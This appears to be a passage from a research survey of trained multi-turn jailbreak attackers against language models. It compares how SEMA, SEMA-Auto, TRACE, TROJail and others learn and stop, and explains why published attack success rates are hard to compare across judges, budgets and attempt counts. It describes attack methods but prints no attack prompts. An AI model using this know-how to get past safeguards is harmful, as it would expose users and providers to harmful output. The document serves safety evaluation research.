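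The attacker with the shared score already beats SEMA and TROJail by more than 9 points on the three-attempt measure, so turn-level credit cannot explain most of MJ's published lead. Some of the lead comes from a newer attacker model. With the older Qwen2.5 model that Park and colleagues used for SEMA, the dynamic version averages 89.1% and the static version 92.9%.

Even the one-attempt gain could come from either the extra information in the reward or the way training distributes the reward across turns. The MJ attackers learned from the scores of all five replies, while the other attacker learned only from the score of the last. Giving every turn the sum of all five scores would separate the two explanations, but Park and colleagues did not include that version in this comparison.

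Rewarding every harmful reply also suits a test that counts success at any turn. Among successful attacks, dynamic MJ first succeeded after 1.67 turns on average and SEMA after 3.06. When only the last reply counted and each attacker had one attempt, MJ succeeded 71.4% of the time on the training target and SEMA 71.1%. On the other targets, MJ succeeded 57.2% of the time and SEMA 43.9%.

### The extra queries

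TRACE's removal test needs one new reply from the target for each turn it removes, so a five-turn success needs four. The test skips failed conversations and those with fewer than three turns, and the trained attacker often succeeds within two. TRACE therefore made only slightly more target calls per conversation than plain GRPO (3.16 versus 3.08) when He, Wen and colleagues trained against GPT-OSS-20B.

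That count leaves out a preliminary step. Before training with TRACE, the researchers ran plain GRPO against each target to learn what successful conversations looked like. The paper doesn't report how well plain GRPO would do with the same additional training, so the gain attributed to the blame rule was not measured against a baseline with the same amount of training.

MJ needs no repeated replies, but its training conversations always run for five turns, even after an early success. Park and colleagues say they otherwise matched conditions when comparing MJ with the shared score, so extra target queries probably do not explain the one-attempt gain. Unlike TRACE's removal test, MJ depends on the judge giving meaningful scores to mid-conversation replies.

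Turn-level credit has not become standard. SEMA-Auto, released by Feng and colleagues in October 2026, still computes one advantage per conversation, but its attacker decides before each message whether to continue. Training is meant to teach the attacker to use fewer turns, which would remove some wasted messages without measuring each message's contribution.

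## Does the attacker need to see the replies?

SEMA-Auto, from the group that built SEMA, drops SEMA's fixed plan and reads each reply before writing the next message. An attacker can use a reply to choose its next message and to decide whether to send another. Comparisons of open-loop and closed-loop attackers usually change both uses at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

### What reading the replies costs

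Feng and colleagues defended fixed plans in the SEMA paper as easier to search and less prone to drift. In the SEMA-Auto study, they treat the fixed plan as a weakness, arguing that an attacker that cannot react when a message fails will do worse against unfamiliar targets.

Feng and colleagues still found signs that replies can distract an attacker. They had an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model hold conversations with a target, then looked at near misses, which are replies that scored just below the threshold for success. The next reply scored lower in 65.7% of these cases and higher in 23.1%. They say that the target's safe redirections distracted the Qwen model, which tended to repeat one message almost unchanged.

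Some of that decline would happen even if the attacker didn't read the replies. If most replies score low, an unusually high score will usually be followed by a lower one. Taking the same measurement on fixed plans would show how much of the decline comes from reading. *Not All Turns Matter* describes a similar pattern in trained attackers, whose failed conversations often end in harmless messages, especially against GPT-OSS-20B. But the harmless messages could be a result of the failure as well as a cause of it.

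Feedback does not always help across separate attempts either. In tests described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), attempts that drew on earlier failures succeeded less often than independent repeats of the first attempt.

A closed-loop attacker also needs a check on whether the latest reply fulfils the request, so that it can stop at the right moment. Crescendo, X-Teaming, TROJail and TRACE use a separate judge that scores every reply during the attack. Using a judge adds computation, makes the attack depend on that judge's standards and can inflate the measured success rate.

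### An attacker that decides when to stop

SEMA-Auto has no judge during the attack. Before each message after the first, the attacker decides whether to continue or stop, and writes a new message only if it continues. In the notation used earlier, where $s_t$ is the request plus the conversation so far,

$$d_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad x_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, d_t).$$

Here $d_t$ is the decision and $x_t$ is the next message. The conversation ends when the attacker chooses to stop or reaches the turn limit. Feng and colleagues call this an autonomous attack. They distinguish it from static attacks, which follow a fixed plan, and interactive attacks, which usually rely on a judge.

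### Decision collapse

Within the first one or two updates of ordinary reinforcement learning, the attacker starts making the same decision whatever the target replies, and it never recovers. It either always continues, so every conversation runs to the turn limit, or always stops, so the attack consists of a single message. Feng and colleagues call this decision collapse. Two of their runs that differed only in random seed collapsed in opposite directions.

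One of their three reasons is that the untrained model is bad at recognising success. It stopped after 35.0% of outright refusals, and it continued after 56.9% of replies that fulfilled the request but carried a disclaimer. Changing the order in which the instructions listed the two options moved its stopping rate from 3.9% to 44%. Since the model hardly distinguishes success from failure, an update that makes it stop more often after successes also makes it stop more often after failures.

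Another reason is that a reward can only affect choices the attacker actually makes. Once no conversation in a group stops early, none receives the bonus for stopping, so the bonus creates no difference in reward for GRPO to learn from.

The last reason is that GRPO's advantage combines the stopping decision with the success of the attack, because it compares whole conversations. Whether the attacker should stop depends only on the latest reply. A conversation in which the attacker stopped at the right moment can still have a negative advantage if the others in its group scored higher.

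Feng and colleagues tried bonuses for correct stopping, penalties for extra turns and several changes to the advantage. In one run, they blocked all direct updates to the decision and trained only the messages. The decision still collapsed in the same direction as before, so updates to the messages were enough to cause the collapse.

Their solution is to train the decision separately, by supervised learning. Let $p$ be the probability that the attacker stops rather than continues, and let $y$ be 1 if the training scorer rates the latest reply as a success and 0 otherwise. The loss for one decision is

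$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stop}} = -\big[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\big].$$

Training adds a small multiple of this loss to the GRPO loss, which still rewards the attacker for the final reply.

The supervised loss can work where rewards fail because it doesn't need the attacker to stop. Suppose the attacker's probability of stopping, $p$, is only 0.001 at each decision. The chance that it never stops in 100 decisions is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, and in that case a bonus for stopping has no effect. The supervised loss still changes the log-odds of stopping, in proportion to $y - p$. After a successful reply, $y - p$ is $1 - 0.001 = 0.999$, which is close to the strongest possible push towards stopping. The label also depends only on the latest reply, not on how the rest of the group did.

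The decision to continue or stop still collapsed when Feng and colleagues applied the supervised loss to an attacker that had skipped the first stage of training. In that stage, the training program plays the untrained model's fixed plans against a target. The scorer then determines at each point whether the attacker should have continued or stopped, and the attacker learns from the labelled conversations.

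SEMA-Auto still depends on a judge, but during training rather than during the attack. If the judge mistakes a harmless answer for a success, the attacker can learn to stop at that kind of answer.

Decision collapse also happens outside jailbreaking. Feng and colleagues cite similar failures in models that choose between long reasoning and a direct answer, and in search agents that keep searching after they have enough information.

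### Results against fixed plans

The main comparison uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open-weight model that none of the trained attackers had trained against. On AdvBench, with one attempt and only the last reply counting, SEMA-Auto succeeded on 76.0% of requests and took 3.0 turns on average. The best static attacker, SEMA, succeeded on 54.8% with a fixed seven turns, and the best interactive one, X-Teaming, succeeded on 43.8% with an average of 3.7 turns.

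SEMA-Auto averaged 82.6% on AdvBench across five targets, and SEMA averaged 74.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which both had trained against, SEMA was slightly ahead, at 79.0% to 77.5%. This fits the argument that a fixed plan works well on a familiar target and badly on a new one.

The results for TRACE complicate that argument. Feng and colleagues trained TRACE from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as SEMA-Auto and against the same target, and TRACE also reads every reply. The table gives success rates on AdvBench under the HarmBench classifier, the judge that TRACE uses.

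| Attacker | Reads replies | Llama-3.1-8B (training target) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | No | 88.1% | 63.5% |
| TRACE | Yes | 90.2% | 34.2% |
| SEMA-Auto | Yes | 88.5% | 82.7% |

All three attackers do about equally well on the training target. On the new target, the two that read replies finish first and last, almost 50 points apart, so reading replies doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer. TRACE and SEMA-Auto differ in their rewards, in how they stop, and in other ways, and some of those differences must matter a great deal.

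Crescendo provides another indirect test. It interacted with each target directly in the SEMA-Auto study, whereas Feng and colleagues used replays in the original SEMA study. On the same three targets, its average success rate was lower with direct interaction than with replays on AdvBench (33.7% versus 39.9%) but higher on HarmBench (46.5% versus 40.9%). Other parts of the setup may have changed between the studies, but these results show no consistent gain from reading the target's own replies.

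It is easier to show that SEMA-Auto uses fewer turns. It averaged 2.7 turns on AdvBench and 3.7 on HarmBench across the five targets, while SEMA always used seven. The median successful SEMA-Auto attack took two turns on both test sets. Failed attacks averaged 5.5 turns on AdvBench and 7.6 on HarmBench, so the attacker seems to detect most successes and keep going after failures.

Attacks with fewer turns also took less time. Feng and colleagues timed versions of the attackers trained against GPT-OSS-120B, the larger sibling of GPT-OSS-20B, on all 159 HarmBench requests. SEMA-Auto took 31 minutes, TRACE 1.2 hours and SEMA 1.8 hours. SEMA's figure now includes the time spent sending its plans to the target.

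### How much of the lead comes from stopping

Of the AdvBench conversations in which SEMA succeeded at some turn, 16.3% no longer counted as successes by the last reply, compared with 5.1% for SEMA-Auto. Some of SEMA-Auto's lead must therefore come from stopping before a successful conversation turns into a failure, and better messages may explain less of the lead than the headline figures suggest.

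Counting a success at any turn gives a rough estimate of how much SEMA would gain from a perfect rule for stopping, because a later refusal no longer cancels an earlier success. The table shows averages over the five targets.

| Test set and attacker | Last reply counts | Any reply counts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, SEMA | 74.5% | 88.6% |
| AdvBench, SEMA-Auto | 82.6% | 87.0% |
| HarmBench, SEMA | 67.4% | 83.8% |
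| HarmBench, SEMA-Auto | 82.2% | 88.8% |

SEMA-Auto's 8-point lead on AdvBench disappears, and its lead on HarmBench shrinks from about 15 points to 5. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the HarmBench lead falls from 23 points to 7.

Feng and colleagues object that this measure favours SEMA, which always has seven replies that could count, while SEMA-Auto usually stops after three or four. They therefore also counted only the first three turns, and SEMA-Auto led by 3 points on AdvBench and 11 on HarmBench. That comparison puts SEMA at a disadvantage because it cuts off its plan before the end. Even so, SEMA succeeded within three turns on 82.2% of AdvBench requests, compared with 74.5% when it had to finish its plan and only the last reply counted, so much of its shortfall came from being unable to stop once it had succeeded.

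The rest of SEMA-Auto's lead may not come from reading the replies. SEMA started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and SEMA-Auto from a Qwen model, and a stronger model scored SEMA-Auto's training conversations. The starting model can matter almost as much as the method. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash and AdvBench, SEMA-Auto succeeded on 76.0% of requests with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but 58.1% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. That 18-point difference is nearly as large as SEMA-Auto's 21-point lead over SEMA. Across the five targets, the small Llama version averaged 74.7% on AdvBench, almost the same as SEMA, and 72.1% on HarmBench, about 5 points more than SEMA. Since it is less than half SEMA's size, this is modest evidence in favour of the new method as a whole.

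In Feng and colleagues' ablations, the stopping loss made the attacker better at recognising success, as intended. They measured this by averaging the attacker's accuracy on cases where it should stop and cases where it should continue, so an attacker that always makes the same choice scores 0.5. Plain GRPO scored 0.597, and the score rose to 0.921 as they gave the stopping loss more weight. The best alternative, a penalty for extra turns, scored 0.724 with the Qwen attacker but 0.500 with the small Llama one. The stopping loss also gave a higher attack success rate than plain GRPO at every weight they tried.

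The attacker could read the replies in all these versions. The experiments vary the training stages, the form of the decision marker and how the attacker learns to stop, so they cannot show how much worse it would do without the replies.

In one ablation, Feng and colleagues varied how harmful a reply had to be before the attacker learned to treat it as a success. With one of the looser definitions, the attacker averaged 1.02 turns, so it almost always sent a single message, before there was any reply to read. With the strictest definition, it averaged 2.47 turns. The final validation reward was nearly the same in all five runs, between 0.919 and 0.937. This suggests that the attacker gained very little from continuing the conversation with the target it had trained against. Replies may still matter on harder or unfamiliar targets, which this ablation did not cover.

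### An experiment that would settle the question

The component-by-component comparison by Zhang and colleagues is the closest existing design. It also separates attacks that write their messages in advance from those that write them during the conversation. Crescendo and X-Teaming both write during the conversation, and an attack combining parts of the two beat both on 19 of 21 targets. But the message-writing components differ in strategy as well as in access to replies, and none of these attackers is trained.

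A decisive test would train two attackers, one that sees the target's replies and one that sees only its own earlier messages. Both would start from the same base model, train with the same reward, write one message at a time, send the same number of messages to the target, and be evaluated by the same judge. Hiding the replies only at test time would be unfair, because it would disrupt an attacker that had learned to rely on them.

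*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a study of mental-health conversations, makes a similar comparison. Its simulated user either follows a set path regardless of the replies or adapts to them. But the adaptive mode relies on a judge and a planner, and in a test of attackers both versions would need the same help.

An experiment would have to vary stopping separately from whether the attacker sees replies. It could run each attacker once with a fixed number of turns and once with an outside judge that ends the conversation after a success. If the attacker that sees no replies catches up when the judge can stop it, the replies were mainly useful for deciding when to stop. If it still does worse, and the gap is wider on unfamiliar targets, there is a much stronger case that attackers use the replies to adapt.

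The experiment would also need repeated training runs. If results vary as much as DialTree's did, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, six runs of each version would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. SEMA and SEMA-Auto still differ by about 5 points on HarmBench when any reply counts, and the same chance of detecting a difference that small would require about 23 runs of each version.

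*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, lists details that any multi-turn test should report, including the turn limit, any hidden signals the attacker can see, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether one harmful reply is enough for success. Replaying finished attacks cannot replace an experiment that tests whether the attacker needs to see the replies. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) keeps the attacker's messages fixed and measures how much of the earlier conversation can be deleted with the target still complying. This tests how much context the target needs, but the attacker may have needed the deleted replies to write its later messages.

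## Can the published success rates be compared?

X-Teaming, an attack that needs no training, is a baseline in both the TROJail and TRACE experiments. Xiong and colleagues report that it succeeded on 85.00% of HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Not All Turns Matter* reports 46.54% for the same attack, target and test set. For ActorAttack, the two papers report 72.50% and 34.59%, respectively.

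### Tracing a 38-point gap

The table shows how the two experiments were set up.

| | Xiong and colleagues | *Not All Turns Matter* |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests | 200 | 159 |
| Judge | HarmBench classifier, threshold 0.9 | HarmBench classifier, threshold 0.9 |
| Attempts per request | 3 | 1 |
| Turn limit | 5 for TROJail, not stated for the baselines | 5 |
| Stopping rule | First reply the judge accepts | First reply the judge accepts |
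| Search allowed to the baselines | Not stated | One strategy (X-Teaming) or one actor (ActorAttack) per request |

Both studies used the same judge and general stopping rule, so these probably don't explain the gap. The choice of requests is unlikely to be the main cause either, because X-Teaming's two scores are even further apart on JailbreakBench (89.09% and 41.81%), where both studies used 55 requests.

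The number of attempts matters much more. If X-Teaming succeeded with probability 0.4654 on every request, three independent attempts would raise its success rate to $1 - 0.5346^3$, or 84.7%. The next table repeats this calculation for other cases on HarmBench. All the one-attempt figures come from the TRACE experiments. The measured three-attempt figures come from the TROJail experiments in the first four rows and from the TRACE experiments in the last two.

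| Attacker and target | One attempt | Three attempts, calculated | Three attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.5% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| X-Teaming, Llama-3.1-8B | 38.4% | 76.6% | 77.0% |
| ActorAttack, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.6% | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| ActorAttack, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6% | 65.0% | 59.0% |
| Untrained Qwen attacker, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.9% | 83.2% | 76.1% |
| TROJail, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.4% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

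The close match in the first three rows is partly luck. The calculation wrongly assumes that all requests are equally hard, and its estimates are 7 points too high in the last two rows. The untrained Qwen attacker is a better basis for estimating how much X-Teaming gains from extra attempts, because its one-attempt success rate is nearly the same. It gains 31 points from two more attempts. If X-Teaming gains about as much, extra attempts account for most of the 38-point gap. The search budget and the models that ran X-Teaming may account for the rest, but Xiong and colleagues do not state either.

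The two studies report nearly the same success rate for TROJail itself when they count attempts the same way. Xiong and colleagues report 92.00% on HarmBench against Qwen2.5-7B, and the rerun in *Not All Turns Matter* reached 91.78%.

Siren's results are harder to reconcile. Zhao and Zhang reported success rates of up to 90% and 70% against two commercial targets, and an average of 64% over six targets for their Mistral attacker. In the table by Xiong and colleagues, Siren averages only 47.14% over four open-weight targets and three test sets, even with three attempts. Some difference is expected, because Zhao and Zhang used older targets, a different judge and apparently only 50 requests. But in the TRACE experiments, Siren averaged 64.75% with only one attempt. On HarmBench against Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 74.63% with one attempt in the TRACE experiments and 46.17% with three attempts in the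 TROJail experiments.

Extra attempts cannot lower a success rate, so something else must differ, possibly the attacker itself. The TRACE experiments used a released version of Siren built on Qwen2.5-7B, while Xiong and colleagues do not say which version they tested. In Zhao and Zhang's own ablation, Siren's results varied by more than 25 points depending on the training examples.

These differences also change how the methods rank. X-Teaming and ActorAttack are well ahead of Siren in one table and well behind it in the other.

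Even within one paper, the same success rate can differ by several points. *Not All Turns Matter* gives TROJail's one-attempt success rate on JailbreakBench against Qwen2.5-7B as 81.13%, 83.64% and 78.18% in three different tables. The paper's own margin of error for the last figure, which is based on only 55 requests, is about 8 points.

### When two rates answer the same question

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out conditions under which success rates support a conclusion about which attack is stronger or which model is safer. They treat a published ASR as an estimate of an unknown quantity, the probability $\alpha$ that an attack achieves its goal. That probability has no fixed meaning until researchers specify a threat model with three parts:

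- a definition of success
- the range of harmful requests from which the test set is drawn
- the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and what resources it has

They also need a rule for combining several attempts at the same request into one verdict.

Chouldechova and colleagues' first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A larger trial would make both numbers more precise, but the comparison would still be wrong. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each published rate is a sound measurement of its underlying probability. Confidence intervals quantify random variation but don't show that either condition holds.

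Their main example concerns single-message attacks. In an earlier study, Huang and colleagues compared a method that only varies the target's sampling settings with GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Against a Llama 2 chat model, they reported success rates of 89% for the first method and 31% for GCG. For the first method, the team sampled 8 replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, they sampled a single reply. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the figures are little evidence of which method is better.

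Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 100 requests and 49 replies under each setting. With one reply per request, the success rate stayed at about 20% for all but the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose steadily with randomness. More random sampling made success less likely on many requests but raised the chance from practically zero to a small one on others. Over 49 tries, raising a request's success rate from 0 to 5% adds 92 percentage points to the chance of at least one success, while lowering it from 60% to 40% barely changes that chance.

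Repeating an unmodified request is a strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, with very random sampling, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best method reached 88%, also with about 50 tries. The two experiments used different judges, so the 5-point difference is only a rough guide. Still, a study that counts the best of many attempts should show that its method beats repeating the unmodified request the same number of times. Neither the TROJail nor the TRACE comparison includes that baseline.

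The test requests can also undermine validity. The same 160 requests include ten on political activities, a category in which the earlier comparison had reported success rates above 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that the provider's policy clearly prohibited complying with one of the ten and clearly allowed complying with two, and that the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests does not show that a model is unsafe.

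ASR@3 and ASR@392 are both reasonable measures, but two success rates can be compared only if they use the same rule for counting attempts. A rate that allows many attempts better describes the risk from someone who can retry easily, while ASR@1 better describes the risk from someone whose account is blocked after one failure. The need for a common rule doesn't apply to testers who are looking for examples of failures and claim no rate.

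### How attempts can separate two equal attackers

In a hypothetical comparison, method A succeeds with probability 0.4 on every request, while method B succeeds with probability 0.8 on half of the requests and never on the rest. Attempts are independent.

| | ASR@1 | ASR@3 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 40% | 78.4% | 99.4% |
| Method B | 40% | 49.6% | 50.0% |

Suppose method A succeeds with probability 0.4 on every request, while method B succeeds with probability 0.8 on half the requests and never on the rest. Both have a 40% success rate with one attempt. With three independent attempts per request, the share of requests on which at least one succeeds (ASR@3) is $1 - 0.6^3$, or about 78%, for A and $0.5 \times (1 - 0.2^3)$, or about 50%, for B. More attempts can't raise B above 50%, because it always fails on half the requests. The order can also reverse. If B instead succeeded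 with probability 0.9 on its half, it would lead A by 5 points with one attempt and trail by 28 with three.

Measured differences between attackers also depend on $k$. In the TRACE experiments on HarmBench against Llama-3.1-8B, the success rates with one attempt were 79.66% for TRACE and 63.94% for TROJail. With three attempts, they were 92.45% and 83.65%, so TRACE's lead shrank from about 16 points to 9. The three-attempt results alone would therefore understate TRACE's advantage in a single conversation.

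Researchers could remove much of this ambiguity by publishing the number of successes for each request, which would let others estimate the success rate for any smaller number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because, they say, experimenters often did not keep the detailed records needed to correct a comparison afterwards.

### How a judge's errors enter the result

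Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. With one attempt per request, the expected published rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with two equally vulnerable target systems ($\alpha = 0.5$ for both). The judge is right 80% of the time on both but makes different kinds of errors on each. The error rates in the table follow from their figures.

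| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 46% |
| System 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 60% |

System 2 looks 14 points less safe only because the judge's errors differ. Using the same judge for both systems therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison, and neither does equal accuracy.

A researcher who knows both error rates can calculate the true success rate as $\alpha = (\text{ASR} - \text{FPR})/(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$. For system 2, this gives $(0.60 - 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5$. The researcher would have to measure the error rates separately for each attack and target, which Chouldechova and colleagues say jailbreak studies rarely do. They cite an older model whose style of safe answer was often misclassified by two judges, and attacks with garbled text, which may produce confused replies that judges misclassify as compliance.

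In studies of trained attackers, the measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. Xiong and colleagues had four judges score attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. ActorAttack's success rate ranged from 38.5% under a commercial model to 91.5% under the safety classifier Qwen3Guard. TROJail ranked first under every judge, but ActorAttack ranked above MTSA under Qwen3Guard and below it under the other three.

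Xiong and colleagues chose their main judge by comparing several candidates with GPT-4o on 100 replies from each of three test sets. The HarmBench classifier agreed with GPT-4o most often, on 82%, 95% and 82% of the replies. However, either model may disagree with a human expert, and the 18% disagreement on two of the test sets is larger than many of the differences in success rate that papers report between attacks.

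The TRACE experiments also used three judges. The table gives one-attempt averages over three open-weight targets and three test sets.

| Attacker | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, trained on two targets | 87.1% | 86.0% | 77.7% |
| TRACE, trained on one target | 85.0% | 81.5% | 80.7% |
| TROJail | 70.0% | 71.4% | 62.4% |
| Siren | 64.8% | 67.7% | 67.4% |
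| X-Teaming | 38.4% | 43.9% | 36.7% |
| ActorAttack | 36.6% | 38.3% | 41.2% |
| Crescendo | 28.7% | 36.4% | 23.8% |

TRACE has the highest success rate under all three judges. TROJail beats Siren by 5 points under the HarmBench classifier, which supplied TROJail's training reward, but trails Siren by 5 points under GPT-4o.

Success rates for all three attackers that learned from the HarmBench classifier fell by 4 to 10 points when GPT-4o judged the replies, while the rate for Siren, which had not learned from it, rose by 3. This would be expected if those three attackers had partly learned that classifier's quirks. But the rate for Crescendo, which has no training, also fell by 5 points, so GPT-4o may be stricter about some kinds of reply.

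### Stopping at the judge's mistakes

Even an untrained attacker can benefit from a judge's errors if it stops as soon as the judge accepts a reply. If an attack never gets a harmful answer but the judge wrongly accepts 5% of harmless replies, the attack's measured success rate is 5% when only one final reply counts. If the attack runs for up to five turns and stops at the first accepted reply, the rate is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%. With three such attempts, the rate is 54%.

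The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In practice, a judge that rejects one harmless reply will often reject a similar one, so the inflation should be smaller. A second judge with different weaknesses would catch most of the errors. If it also accepted 5% of harmless replies, independently of the first, the 54% would drop to about 3%.

Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, since an attacker that gets a few lucky false positives may learn to produce more of them.

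Feng and colleagues' SEMA-Auto study provides some indirect evidence on the size of the effect. SEMA and SEMA-Auto do not consult a judge during an attack, so they cannot stop when a judge wrongly counts an attempt as a success. Their AdvBench success rates on both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were still 7 to 11 percentage points lower under the study's main judge than under the HarmBench classifier. A similar drop for an attacker that does stop on a judge's verdict therefore does not prove that it exploited the judge's mistakes.

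SEMA's success rate on AdvBench rises by 14 points when any of its seven replies can count. Judge errors may also explain part of this gain, since each extra reply is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. The published totals cannot show how large that part is.

TRACE's results suggest a limit to how much an attacker gains from being scored by the classifier it trained with. The HarmBench classifier supplied TRACE's reward, determined when it stopped and scored the result, yet TRACE's success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Flash was only 34.2%. False positives therefore cannot have contributed more than 34.2 percentage points there. They could be more common on the target TRACE trained against, where it had learned which messages produced replies that the classifier accepted.

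### Five attacks under one budget

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to separate an attack from the conditions of its test. The framework divides every attack into five interchangeable parts:

- the evaluation function, which scores replies
- the strategy, which gives the conversation a general direction
- the generator, which writes the messages
- the refinement rule, which revises messages that failed
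- the flow control, which decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop

The team tested five untrained attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. Three were Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorAttack (under its later name, ActorBreaker). The other two were Chain of Attack, which moves the conversation closer to the harmful request in stages, and Foot-In-The-Door, which builds on small acts of compliance. In the large-budget setting, each attack used its original configuration and had up to 50 exchanges with the target. In the small-budget setting, each had at most 10 exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts.

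They also scored the attacks with each method's own judge and then under a stricter rule that required three judges to agree. The table shows averages calculated from the published results for two commercial and two open-weight targets.

| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 88.7% | 68.4% | 38.9% | 32.7% |
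| Foot-In-The-Door | 85.9% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| X-Teaming | 77.8% | 54.5% | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| Crescendo | 57.9% | 58.8% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| ActorAttack | 53.0% | 23.8% | 34.0% | 16.7% |

Crescendo moves from fourth place in the first column to first place in the last. X-Teaming, Chain of Attack and ActorAttack lose 20 to 29 points when the only change is a smaller budget. All three depend on trying again, with a new strategy, from an earlier point or with a new actor. Foot-In-The-Door loses little with the smaller budget, but loses 66 points when two other judges have to confirm its successes.

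How X-Teaming compares with Crescendo depends on how much search the attacker can do. With three judges, X-Teaming leads by 12 points under the large search budget and trails by 3 under the small one. The 3-point difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Requiring three judges to agree can only lower a success rate, and it will reject some real successes, so the last two columns are not the true rates either. But they do show that judging errors differ between attacks, as Chouldechova and colleagues warn. Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorAttack all used the same type of five-point judge, yet under the large budget their success rates fell by 8, 15 and 19 points when the other judges had to agree.

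In the two earlier studies, the results for Chain of Attack differ even more than those for X-Teaming. It averages 88.7% in the first column here, but Xiong and colleagues measured 5.80% across their four open-weight targets. On HarmBench, the two studies tested it against slightly different versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found 83.7% and 2.5%, respectively. Budget and judge explain part of this difference. But Zhang and colleagues still measured 34.6% on that model under the strict rule and small budget, so the implementations probably differ too.

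To find out which parts matter, Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and replaced its generator with those of the other attacks, then tested refinement rules, and then flow control. They kept the best version after each stage. Every replacement for Crescendo's generator lowered the success rate substantially. But this procedure doesn't test every combination, so a generator that did badly with Crescendo's other parts might do better with different ones.

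They also tested whether an attack needs a list of different strategies. They ran Crescendo's generator repeatedly with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control, using one fixed strategy and random sampling. They compared this with X-Teaming's generator, which used a new strategy for each run. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming improved more slowly but eventually caught up. Repetition alone can therefore produce gains that a paper might credit to its variety of strategies.

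Finally, the team combined Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. The combined attack beat both Crescendo and X-Teaming on 19 of 21 targets. For this test the team fixed the budget but used only the five-point judge, and the attack's flow control also relies on scores of this kind. The result may therefore include some of the judge errors that the three-judge rule was meant to remove.

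MT-JailBench does not rank trained attackers because it did not test any. The framework could include one as a new generator, with the same budget and judges as the others.

### What makes an attack efficient

Papers call an attacker efficient on the basis of several different counts:

- **Turns:** the exchanges in the final conversation.
- **Attempts:** the separate conversations allowed for each request, which is the $k$ in ASR@k.
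- **Target queries:** all messages the target answers, including retries and exchanges that the attacker later removes from the conversation.
- **Judge calls:** all replies that a judge scores during the attack.
- **Training cost:** the computing time and queries used before the first test attack.

A paper can accurately describe an attack as five-turn even if it sends up to 30 queries to the target for a single request, because it may allow one retry per turn and three attempts. If a judge checks every reply, the attack also makes up to 30 judge calls.

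Xiong and colleagues count calls to all the models involved. Per attack, X-Teaming needed 28.8 calls on average, ActorAttack 26.7, MTSA 12.2 and TROJail 6.5. The total is a fair guide to waiting time, but it counts a call to a small attacker the same as one to a large commercial planner. It also counts target queries, which can cost money and alert the provider, the same as calls to a small judge, which a tester can run privately.

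*Not All Turns Matter* instead compares success rates against the number of target calls, and TRACE does better than its baselines by that measure. This count leaves out the work of planners and judges, so readers cannot combine it with Xiong and colleagues' figures.

Training an attacker takes a fixed amount of computing time, regardless of how many requests are run afterward. Training TROJail took about 25 hours on four GPUs. One TRACE run took about 4 hours on four GPUs of the same type, although TRACE also needs a preliminary run against each target. Untrained attacks skip training but use more resources for every request. Which approach uses fewer resources overall depends on how many requests a tester wants to run and whether the attacker needs retraining for each new target.

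### The main methods side by side

The table compares the trained attackers by how they learn and how researchers tested them. It leaves out success rates because the metrics differ. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Method | Learning signal | Reads replies | Metric | Test judge | Cost of an attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | Immediate reply | Yes | Flipping rate | Its own safety reward model | — | — |
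| Siren | Successful conversations, then preferred messages | Yes | ASR | GPT-4 | Fewer turns than ActorAttack | — |
| MTSA | Messages ranked by how the conversation ends | Yes | ASR@3 in the TROJail experiments | HarmBench classifier in those experiments | 12.2 model calls | About 21 hours |
| SEMA | Last reply | No | ASR@1, last reply | Three judges | Seven turns in the SEMA-Auto experiments | — |
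| TROJail | Last reply plus two scores per turn | Yes | ASR@3, stops at success | HarmBench classifier | 6.5 model calls | About 25 hours |
| DialTree | Success at any turn, compared across branches | Yes | ASR@1, any turn | GPT-4o | At most five turns | — |
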